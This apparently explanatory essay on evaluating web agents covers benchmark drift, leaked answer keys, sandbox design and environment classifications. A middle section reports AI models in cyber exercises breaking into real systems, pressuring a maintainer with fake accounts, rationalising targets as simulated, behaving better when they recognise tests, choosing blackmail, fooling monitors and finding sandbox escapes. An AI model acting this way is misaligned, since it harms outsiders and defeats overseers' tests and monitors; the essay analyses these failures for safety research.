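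GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a sandbox benchmark, about 25 points below its score on live websites. A sandbox can therefore be the harder test, even though its pages are cleaner. The gap doesn't measure the effect of live conditions, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and grading.

### Finding the answers online

An agent that can search the web may find the test it is taking. Researchers often publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can repeat their experiments, and their papers quote examples. When an agent reads these during a test, it is called *search-time contamination*. Using questions written after the model's training ended does not prevent this, because the agent can find the answers during the test.

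Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of agents obtaining the official answers to AssistantBench, a set of questions that agents answer by browsing. The answers came from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, or from papers on a public archive. Some agents searched for the benchmark itself instead of working on the task. The researchers discovered this by using a language model to search the agents' logs. Scores alone would not have revealed it, because a copied answer counts the same as one the agent worked out.

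The researchers found only eight cases in 1,634 logs from AssistantBench and two other benchmarks. The effect on an agent's score grows with the share of leaked answers it can find. If an agent can solve half of all tasks honestly and finds leaked answers to a random 10% of them all, its score rises from 50% to 55%.

AssistantBench uses questions whose answers stay the same, so they can be graded automatically even as the web changes. Fixed answers also make a live benchmark more vulnerable to leaks, because a leaked answer remains useful for years. If a question instead asks for today's cheapest flight, an agent cannot copy the answer from a list published last year, but a grader cannot use that list to check the answer either.

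Testers need detailed records to find contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines agents that answer questions from six medical benchmarks. Most of its experiments use Tongyi Deep Research because that system records every query, page visited and reasoning step. If a commercial agent returns only a final answer and a list of sources, testers may be unable to tell whether it read the answer key. They could block sites that host benchmarks, but copies may exist elsewhere, and the agent would no longer search the same web as its users.

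### What each remedy gives up

The simplest way to make a web test repeatable is to save dated snapshots of the pages, as the creators of Mind2Web did. But a snapshot contains only the pages that someone saved, so an agent can't explore, and graders may mark a different but valid route as wrong. Pan and colleagues compared snapshots with live sites on 40 tasks. MindAct is a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages, and the other two are general language models:

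| Model | Correct steps on saved pages | Milestones reached on live sites |
|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 35.4% |

The two columns measure different things, so only the rankings are comparable. MindAct ranked first on the saved pages but last on the live web a year later, so a designer who relied on the saved pages would have chosen the wrong model for live use.

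Yuan and colleagues' system, WebForge, instead generates new websites automatically. Language models plan a task, build a website for it and add pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. Another model then carries out the planned solution in a browser to check that it works, and 934 of the 1,260 generated tasks passed. The sites encrypt their data, and some issue a code only after the agent has done what the task requires, so an agent cannot simply look up the result. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 75.9% overall and 58.0% on the hardest tasks.

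Testers can repeat these tasks exactly and easily generate more. However, the sites include only the disturbances that the designers or models built in. Nobody else uses the sites, and no owner redesigns them between tests. Because language models built the sites, their layouts may also be more predictable to language models than those of real sites.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, make the sandbox itself change. Their system, ProEvolve, represents an online shop as a network of data types, such as users and orders, connected by the tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes a change to the network, and the system updates the affected data, tools and tests together. It can add a feature such as paying in installments, add a shortcut that replaces several steps, or remove a tool. Applying these changes in that order produced 50 series of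 four versions, with 3,000 tasks in all. Each task has several stages, and the table shows the percentage of stages that agents completed:

| Model | Original shop | Feature added | Shortcut added | Tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |

After the removal, GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original shop, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Li and colleagues also gave agents records of their work in earlier versions. With these records, most agents made fewer calls but completed no more of the stages, and some completed fewer.

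ProEvolve lets testers put every agent through the same sequence of changes, which the live web never allows. But the agents call tools directly instead of browsing pages, and the system makes only three kinds of change. Li and colleagues also generated new tasks for each version, so some differences between columns may come from the tasks.

Testers who want to use real websites can repair their tasks as the sites change. Pan and colleagues' software replays each recorded solution and reports where it fails, which cut the human work per task to about half of what the original preparation took. But after repairs, next year's test is no longer the same as this year's. Akkil and colleagues recommend removing impossible tasks and recalculating all earlier scores without them. Scores then stay comparable if developers have published their results for each task, but the benchmark shrinks. If 12%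 of tasks expired each year, a benchmark of 300 would have about 158 left after five years. The remaining tasks would tend to be on the most stable parts of the web, so the benchmark would gradually lose the changes that were the reason for testing live.

Repeating the test shows how much a score varies by chance. Pan and colleagues ran each model three times on Mind2Web-Live. GPT-4 averaged 23.1% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, averaged 17.3% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A single run of each model could easily have exaggerated or hidden the difference.

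These figures do not include the luck in the choice of tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of everything people might ask for, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way for GPT-4's score on 104 tasks, and about 5.5 points for Operator's 61.3% on 300 tasks. Three runs on one afternoon in one country also cannot show how the result would differ next month or in another country. Testers could cover more of this variation by spreading the runs over different dates and places. But the average evaluation on Online-Mind2Web cost Kapoor and colleagues more than $450, and they skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

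### An agent and a site at one date

In Russell and Norvig's terms, a score from a live test is an average over an environment class that contains the chosen websites as they were on the day of the test. It is evidence about how the agent would perform on next year's websites only to the extent that those websites resemble this year's. The agent may change too. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a name without telling customers, so a tester who repeats an experiment may unknowingly be testing a different agent.

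When a new agent scores higher than an old one did a year earlier, the difference reflects changes in both the agents and the websites. Testers can separate the two by running both agents on the same day. Suppose the old agent scored 60% last year and scores 50% on the same tasks today, while the new one scores 90%. The new agent is 40 points better on today's web, though comparing it with last year's score would show a gain of only 30. The old agent lost the other 10 points because the sites changed. This comparison requires the old agent to still be available, so developers who retire a model also remove a way to measure how much the web has changed.

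## What if an agent is wrong about whether its environment is real?

Testers usually know whether an agent is in a sandbox or on the live web, but the agent has only its percepts to go by, and a good sandbox produces much the same percepts as the live web. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig argue that what matters is how complex the relationship is among the agent's behavior, its percepts and the performance measure, not whether the environment is real. They make this argument in response to an imagined objection that a program confined to keyboard input and characters on a screen has no "real" environment.

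The textbook classification is a good guide to how difficult a task is. Inspecting parts on a real conveyor belt can be simple, while the internet is artificial and very complex. But mistakes in two equally difficult tasks can have very different consequences. If an agent deletes a customer's records in a copy of an online shop, the testers can reset the copy. If the shop is real, the customer may lose the records permanently.

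A course at the University of New South Wales that follows the same chapter does make the distinction. Its *Classifying AI Tasks* (Blair, 2018) lists "simulated vs. situated or embodied" as the first dimension. In a simulated environment, a separate program supplies the agent's percepts and evaluates its performance. A situated agent acts directly on the actual environment, and an embodied one also has a physical body. Chess is simulated, while robot soccer is both situated and embodied. A high-frequency trading program is situated because it trades real shares, but it isn't embodied because it only sends and receives messages.

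Blair also asks whether chess would become embodied if someone played it on a physical board. It would, but designers normally treat moving the pieces as a separate task from choosing the moves. This supports Russell and Norvig's view for chess, because the best move is the same on a physical board as on a simulated one. This reasoning does not apply to an agent whose best action depends on whether anyone outside the simulation will feel the effects.

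### Exercises that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. For that assessment, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

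All four incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organization's network. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth:

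- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it.
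- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a full replica. When it discovered its mistake, it stopped. In most reruns, however, it continued.

Other companies had similar incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's notice about an outside evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model and a news report in which Google confirmed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

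Blair's extra dimension would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the people who designed the exercises would have made the same mistake as the models and labeled them "simulated".

### More than a mistaken belief

Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. If that were the whole explanation, accurate information would solve the problem. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

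One reason was that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence when it saw it out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only three results, about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

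Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs that the internet was real increased the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. The model changed its actions only when the latest output stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

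The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found an even weaker response in its own investigation. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This time the internet access was deliberate. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

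Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed this incident in a simulation. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its transcript with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

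After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

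Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that a legitimate exercise would never target an uninvolved person, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This is circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue.

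Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task. Someone who still favored the mistaken-belief explanation could point out that the replay really was a simulation, and that the model may have suspected this while it worked. The model's answers to questions don't settle the matter, because the truth of its statements is in doubt. But anyone defending the mistaken-belief explanation has to explain why the model gives one answer when asked and acts as if another were true.

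Anthropic and AISI also got different results when they told Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real. Timing may explain part of this, since Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary. In a separate experiment, Anthropic reminded the model to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns after reading it.

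### How small a risk is small enough?

An agent does not need to be certain that its environment is real to have a good reason to stop. Suppose an action is worth B to the agent's task. The system it affects is real with probability p, and the action does harm H if so. The expected harm is pH, so the action is justified only if

B > pH.

If solving an exercise is worth 1 unit and breaking into a real company's database does 1,000 units of harm, then p, the probability that the target is real, has to be below 0.001 for acting to be worthwhile. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%, which would make the expected harm 50 times the benefit. Anthropic then asked why it was proceeding, and the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. Even at 1%, the expected harm would be 10 times the benefit. Acting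 can therefore be a mistake even when an agent correctly believes that its environment is probably simulated.

The model also replied that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful. This has some merit, since H is small for that step alone. But it postpones the question until the harmful step, and by then the model's judgment had deteriorated. When Anthropic asked at various points whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers soon after it committed to the plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

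*Intelligent Agents* offers better advice in its discussion of crossing a road. An agent that doesn't look both ways won't perceive an approaching truck, but that doesn't make it rational to cross. The agent should look first, because looking improves its expected performance. Russell and Norvig call this *information gathering*.

How much checking helps depends on how reliable the check is. Take p = 0.05 and the same values for B and H, and suppose that the check is free and always correct when the system is simulated. If it mistakes a real system for a simulated one with probability m, an agent that acts only after the check says "simulated" can expect

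0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × m × (1 − 1,000) = 0.95 − 49.95m.

Stopping is worth 0, so this is better only if m is below about 1.9%. A careless check can therefore be worse than making no attempt. Anthropic's internal research model checked at length and still concluded that the real internet was a replica.

The calculation also has to use the right probability. Opus 4.7 was sure that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the attack was authorized. In such cases, p has to be the probability that the action affects someone who has not agreed to it. None of the original instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

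This calculation is consistent with Russell and Norvig's framework. Whether a system is real can be part of the hidden state, and the performance measure can include harm to outsiders. But a designer who thinks the exercise is isolated from the real world has little reason to include such harm. If the measure counts only the hidden data, H is 0, and an attack on a real company scores as well as an attack on a fictional one.

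### When an agent recognizes a test

An agent can also cause problems by being right about its environment. If it recognizes a test and behaves better as a result, it will look safer than it is. In 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, described a fictional scenario in which a model working in an office could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. The comparison does not prove that this judgment caused the difference, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached.

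This is especially damaging to tests of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explained in 2025 that capability tests examine what a model can do, while alignment tests must establish whether it will misbehave given the opportunity. In a 2026 evaluation, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the test.

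Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish *simulation awareness*, which is recognizing that the surroundings are not real, from *evaluation awareness*, which they use to mean recognizing that the purpose of the exercise is to test alignment. A model that attacks a simulated person because of simulation awareness may look more dangerous than it is, while one that behaves well because of evaluation awareness may look safer.

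Both affected the results when the researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not go ahead:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
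| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because 89% of its runs included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

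Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the apparently large improvement in the Claude models after Mythos 5 came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two models misbehave in 1% of the situations they recognize as tests and in 20% of all others. The older model recognizes half of its tests, so its measured rate is

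0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The newer agent recognizes 90% of the tests, and its measured rate of misbehavior is 2.9%. If neither agent ever mistakes real use for a test, both will misbehave 20% of the time after release. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the designer has averaged performance over an environment class whose members share a feature that real environments lack, and the agent's policy can depend on that feature.

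Järviniemi and colleagues advise against correcting for this by discarding runs in which a model states that its surroundings are simulated. They recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model makes such a statement, correctly or not. Models sometimes make the same statement in real use, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

Such statements can also mislead the systems that supervise agents. Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted to detect sabotage and reckless behavior. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its actions harmed nobody.

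### Training without the internet

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI has applied the same precaution to training, announcing in October 2026 that its most advanced models would no longer have access to the live internet during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

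OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different precautions for research, use by staff and release. During research, models work in sandboxes. Once staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. Because a sandbox can have unknown gaps, OpenAI also had its strongest models look for ways through the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

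The disadvantage is a wider gap between training and use. A copy of the web lacks many of the changes and interruptions that make the live web difficult, so an agent may be less prepared for them. Nobody can be harmed in a sealed sandbox, so p is 0 and pH is 0 however large H is. Any action that helps with the task therefore passes the test B > pH. An agent trained only in such places could learn to treat every website as a copy, since that is always correct in training, and it would then be wrong about real websites as soon as it went into use.

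Designers can reduce this risk by adding simulated bystanders and penalizing the agent for harming them. The agent then has a reason to respect the limits of its task whether or not it thinks the people are real. It may be less useful in some exercises because it refuses harmless actions, but the penalty protects real people if the agent or its designer is wrong about the environment.

Live access alone would not teach caution either. If training rewarded only task completion, an agent could learn to ignore harm to real people, who would suffer that harm while it learned. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access but could not find a single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during its reinforcement learning but did not become more common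 as training continued. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behavior reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which suggests that the content of training matters as well as its realism.

OpenAI also wants developers to document the safety of each frontier training run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the goal of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If the evidence comes from an offline sandbox, developers also have to explain why the model would behave the same way on the real internet. Closely monitored use by OpenAI's own staff can provide some evidence of this before release. But the model can already affect real systems at this stage, so the monitoring has to work from the first day.

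## Would a different list of dimensions do better?

Blair's distinction between simulated and situated tasks is one of many possible additions to the textbook's list. A designer could also record how fast an environment changes, whether new kinds of things appear in it, and how closely it resembles the agent's training. Since anyone can make a list longer, it helps to ask three questions about a proposed dimension:

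- *Does it affect the design?* Russell and Norvig justify their own dimensions this way.
- *Can someone measure it?* Two designers who examine the same environment should reach about the same answer, preferably before they deploy the agent.
- *Does it describe the environment alone, or its relation to an agent?* Both can be useful, and observability already depends on the agent's sensors. But a designer has to reconsider a relational label whenever the agent changes.

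### An agent that shops on the web

Suppose that a user asks an agent to buy a coffee machine from any shop on the web. The lecture slides for *Intelligent Agents* include an agent of this kind, whose environment consists of "current and future" websites, vendors and shippers. Helmert (2019), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Basel, classifies a similar program. The table compares their labels with ones that would suit a shopping agent today:

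| Dimension | Textbook slides | Basel course | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Agents | Single, except in auctions | (Single) | Multi |
| Determinism | Partly deterministic | (Deterministic) | Nondeterministic |
| Episodic or sequential | Sequential | Not included | Sequential |
| Static or dynamic | Semidynamic | (Static) | Dynamic |
| Discrete or continuous | Discrete | Discrete | Discrete |
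| Known or unknown | Not included | Not included | Partly known |

The brackets are Helmert's and seem to mark labels that hold only approximately. Today's environment is dynamic because a product can sell out while the agent compares prices. It is multiagent because some sellers adjust their offers to each shopper. The agent knows how links and forms work, but not the rules of every shop.

The two courses differ on whether shopping is static. Since even the existing dimensions don't produce perfect agreement, it would be unfair to demand it of new ones. The slides also include future websites in their description of the environment, but no row of the table records that new sites will appear.

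### What other researchers list

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identified nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations, including scarce data, delays, very large sets of actions, and limits that the agent must not exceed. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned every obstacle except the need for explanations into an adjustable setting in simulated robot tasks.

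In one task, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. When the researchers changed physical features such as the pole's length after training, the agent's policy often failed completely. They also varied these features between episodes during training. The pole's length ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 times its normal value in the mildest version and from 0.3 to 3 times in the hardest. Wider ranges slowed learning. In some runs, the value rose gradually and then reset, like a part that wears out and is replaced.

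Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat partial observability and non-stationarity as a single challenge, because a robot that can't see the wear in its joints experiences that wear as drift. This is the argument that drift is hidden state. But they test the two separately and discuss different remedies. For missing sensor readings, they suggest giving the agent a memory of recent observations. For changing physics, they discuss training on many variations, planning for the worst case, or having the agent identify the properties of the system it is operating. If dimensions are meant to guide design, these differences are a reason to keep the two separate. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) lists them separately in a longer set of challenges, while noting that one may cause the other.

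One of the nine challenges is close to the question of whether mistakes matter. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues express limits on behavior with a *constrained MDP*, in which the agent maximizes its reward R(π) subject to

C_k(π) ≤ V_k for every limit k.

Here C_k(π) is a cost that the policy π incurs, and V_k is the most the designer allows. For the shopping agent, C could be the money it spends without approval and V could be $50. They warn that violations are likely to be rare in records of past operation, so an agent that learns from those records has few examples of them.

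These settings are easy to measure because the researchers control them. No one can set how often online shops redesign their pages, so a designer has to estimate the rate by watching real sites.

*Environments for general intelligence.* In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) describe eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that they consider important for human-level intelligence. From these they derive twelve requirements for an agent's design, including learning as it works and taking on new tasks without reprogramming. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reproduce the list of characteristics with small changes. One change requires the environment to be open, so that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events.

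Two other characteristics on this list are relevant to the shopping example. The first is that regularities exist at several time scales. A flash sale lasts hours, seasonal discounts return every year, and a shop may keep the same returns policy for a decade. The second is that the agent's existence is long-term. An agent that serves one customer for years can learn what that person likes, while one that starts afresh with every order needs no such memory, even though both use the same websites.

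The list meets the design criterion well, but it is more a specification than a classification. An environment suitable for testing general intelligence should have all the characteristics on the list, and the list provides no scale for comparing environments that have them to different degrees.

*A measure of complexity.* Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, want to predict how much harder an AI system's work will become when it moves from a simulator to the open world. They separate *intrinsic* complexity, which exists without the agent, from *extrinsic* complexity, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. A large rock in the road is a serious obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a bulldozer. They propose three main quantities:

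- *Dimensionality* grows with the number of possible states and actions, such as the number of products on sale.
- *Sparsity* is high when few paths lead to success, for example if only one seller has the right model.
- *Heterogeneity* is high when situations differ widely, as when every shop has its own checkout.

Their main example is an underwater vehicle. In its simulator, any change in a sensor reading reflected a meaningful change in the situation. In the sea, noise produced many different readings of the same situation, so the vehicle's software kept replanning, which can make a vehicle freeze or drift off course. The developers solved the problem by grouping readings into ranges, so here the added complexity did call for a different design.

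A more complex environment doesn't always make a task harder. A city street contains far more objects than a chessboard, but driving forward one yard is easier than beating a strong chess player. Adding boulders to a maze makes it more complex, but can make it easier to solve by blocking wrong turns. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how complexity relates to difficulty.

They also recommend combining the components into a single value but do not give a formula. Even with a formula, the designer would lose useful information. A shop with a million products and a simple checkout might have the same score as one with ten products and a confusing checkout, although the agent needs a better search method in the first and better navigation in the second.

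The paper also measures the size of the smallest agent that can do the task. Researchers trained neural networks to balance a pole under one strength of gravity and tested them under others. Higher scores required networks with more layers, more so when gravity had increased than when it had decreased. The difficulty of a shift therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. A designer can use this method only after testing agents in the new conditions.

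Langley sorts environmental change into four families: space and time, structures, processes, and constraints. These families are based on a description of the environment that is separate from the agent's own model of the world, so the description stays the same if the designer replaces the agent. The scheme was meant for physical agents, and space matters little to a shopping agent. But the other three families still apply, since products and sellers are structures, the effects of a click are processes, and refund rules are constraints.

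Langley suggests that agents will recover more easily from changes to object categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Bai and colleagues' experiments are broadly consistent with this, since distorted layouts harmed web agents less than buttons that needed a double-click. If this pattern holds generally, a designer needs to know which parts of an environment change as well as how fast.

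Recent classifications of environments for language-model agents keep parts of the textbook's list. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), for example, includes observability. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attributes: representation, feedback, timing, observability, stochasticity, continuity, modality and cardinality. These don't include rate of change, openness or reversibility. The survey discusses environments that evolve, but mainly ones that developers change to train an agent, for example by making tasks harder as the agent improves.

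Other lists are shorter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names four features to design: what the agent observes, what it can do, how it earns rewards, and how its episodes begin and end. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) focuses on interactivity and realism. These lists are mainly useful to people who build environments and can choose such features, whereas someone who deploys a shopping agent has to accept the web as it is.

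### What four additions would change

For the shopping agent, the most useful additions are the ones that earlier experiments and incidents exposed. The table shows how each could work:

| Addition | Possible measurement | What it describes | Design choices it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | Repeated visits to a sample of shops | The environment | How often to check for changes, and whether to keep learning |
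| Open or closed sets | New kinds of products, buttons and sellers each month | The environment, given a way of sorting things into kinds | General or specialized actions, and what to do with unfamiliar options |
| Distance from training | Loss of success on recent sites | The agent and the environment together | How much to test, supervise and retrain |
| Real and irreversible mistakes | Terms for refunds and cancellations | Each action | When to ask for approval |

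*Rate of change* has the clearest effect on monitoring. Suppose the agent stores a routine for one shop's checkout, and testing the routine costs $0.50. If the checkout has changed, the outdated routine costs $1 a day until the next test. The shop makes λ changes a day on average, and the agent tests the routine every τ days. A change typically happens halfway between tests, so if changes are rare, the daily cost is about

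0.5/τ + λτ/2.

This is lowest when τ = 1/√λ. If the checkout changes once every 100 days, the agent should test its routine every 10 days, at a total cost of $0.10 a day. If the checkout changes four times as often, the agent should test every 5 days, and the cost doubles.

The rate also determines whether the agent should store a routine. At the best testing interval, the daily cost is √λ dollars. If replaying the routine saves $0.30 a day over working out each checkout afresh, the routine is worth keeping only if λ is below 0.09, or fewer than about one change every 11 days. An agent that learns from its purchases must similarly choose how much old experience to keep, as with SWOP's window.

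*Openness* affects what actions the agent should have. If the designer provides only tools for searching, adding to the cart and paying in full, the agent cannot use a shop's new installment plan or accidentally put its user into debt. An agent that clicks and types can do both. In an open environment, a designer may therefore want general actions and a rule that the agent must consult the user about any unfamiliar kind of payment option. Openness is hard to measure because people can disagree about whether installments are a new kind of action or only a new form of payment. Counting the new things that have already appeared also doesn't show what will appear next.

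*Distance from training* can guide testing and supervision. Before release, the designer can compare the agent's success on recently redesigned shops with its success on shops like those it was trained on. A large gap is a reason to retrain the agent or supervise its first purchases closely.

*Reversibility* determines when the agent should ask permission. Suppose the agent gets 2% of purchases wrong. If returning a coffee machine costs $5, the expected loss from buying it without asking is $0.10. For a non-refundable $400 plane ticket, the expected loss is $8. If a question takes up $1 of the user's time and the user always catches mistakes, the agent should ask about the ticket but not about the coffee machine.

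One website may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets, so reversibility is a property of an action more than of an environment. Doctor and colleagues' idea of sparsity captures part of reversibility, because in a very sparse environment a single wrong choice can put the goal out of reach. But it misses the loss when an agent buys the wrong non-refundable ticket and can still reach its goal by buying the right one with the user's money. The same mistake in a test copy of the website would lose no money, though both agents and designers have been wrong about whether a system was a copy.

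### The case for leaving the list alone

The textbook's list is a teaching aid, and a short list is easier to learn. Seven two-way distinctions produce 128 combinations, and adding four more would raise that to 2,048, most of which would never come up in a course. The 2026 version of Helmert's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* uses five criteria. Helmert uses them to introduce topics such as search, board games and planning, and explains that different environments usually require different algorithms. Otherwise, the course says only that the "real world" combines all the properties that are difficult to handle. The slides for *Intelligent Agents* make almost the same remark.

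A defender of the textbook list can add that "unknown" already covers much of what is supposedly missing. An agent facing a redesigned menu, an unfamiliar payment option or a shop it has never visited doesn't know what its actions will do. Russell and Norvig say that an agent in this position has to learn how its environment works.

This is a good defense of the list in an introductory course, but the list is less useful to people who deploy agents. If 95 of 100 deployed agents work in environments with the same labels, a designer learns almost nothing about how a new agent should differ from the others by finding that its environment has those labels too. Although the list distinguishes chess from taxi driving, it doesn't distinguish a shopping agent that can only fill a cart from one that can spend its user's savings.

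The textbook's dimensions help a designer choose among families of techniques, such as search, planning and learning. A designer who starts with a general language model has already made much of that choice, but still has to decide how often to check for changes, when to update the agent and which actions need approval. The seven labels are of little use for these decisions.

The label "unknown" also doesn't always point to the right remedy. The player of the new video game in *Intelligent Agents* can safely experiment with the buttons, but a shopping agent that tries "Buy now" to see what it does may make a real purchase. Exploration is sensible when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes are permanent, an agent in an equally unknown environment should read the terms or ask its user instead. A designer needs to know whether actions can be reversed to choose between these responses.

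### Describing a range of environments

A designer can describe the range of environments the agent will face and how that range is likely to change, rather than label a single environment. The third edition's environment class and generator provide a starting point. Langley describes change by treating each novelty as a transformation from one possible world to another, so a series of transformations describes a path the environment might take.

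Some developers of language-model agents already train them on ranges of this kind. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes training that varies the starting files and goals, the available actions and their effects, what the agent observes, its budget, and how a checker verifies the finished work. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) treats an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run, and distinguishes new tasks from new environments. For example, asking for a cheaper coffee machine changes only the objective, whereas adding a second step to the checkout changes the rules of interaction. The paper argues that adding more tasks in the same environment is not enough, because general agents need to be competent across environments.

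For the shopping agent, a simple description might divide shops into three groups:

| Kind of shop | Agent's success rate | Share of orders this year | Expected share next year |
|---|---|---|---|
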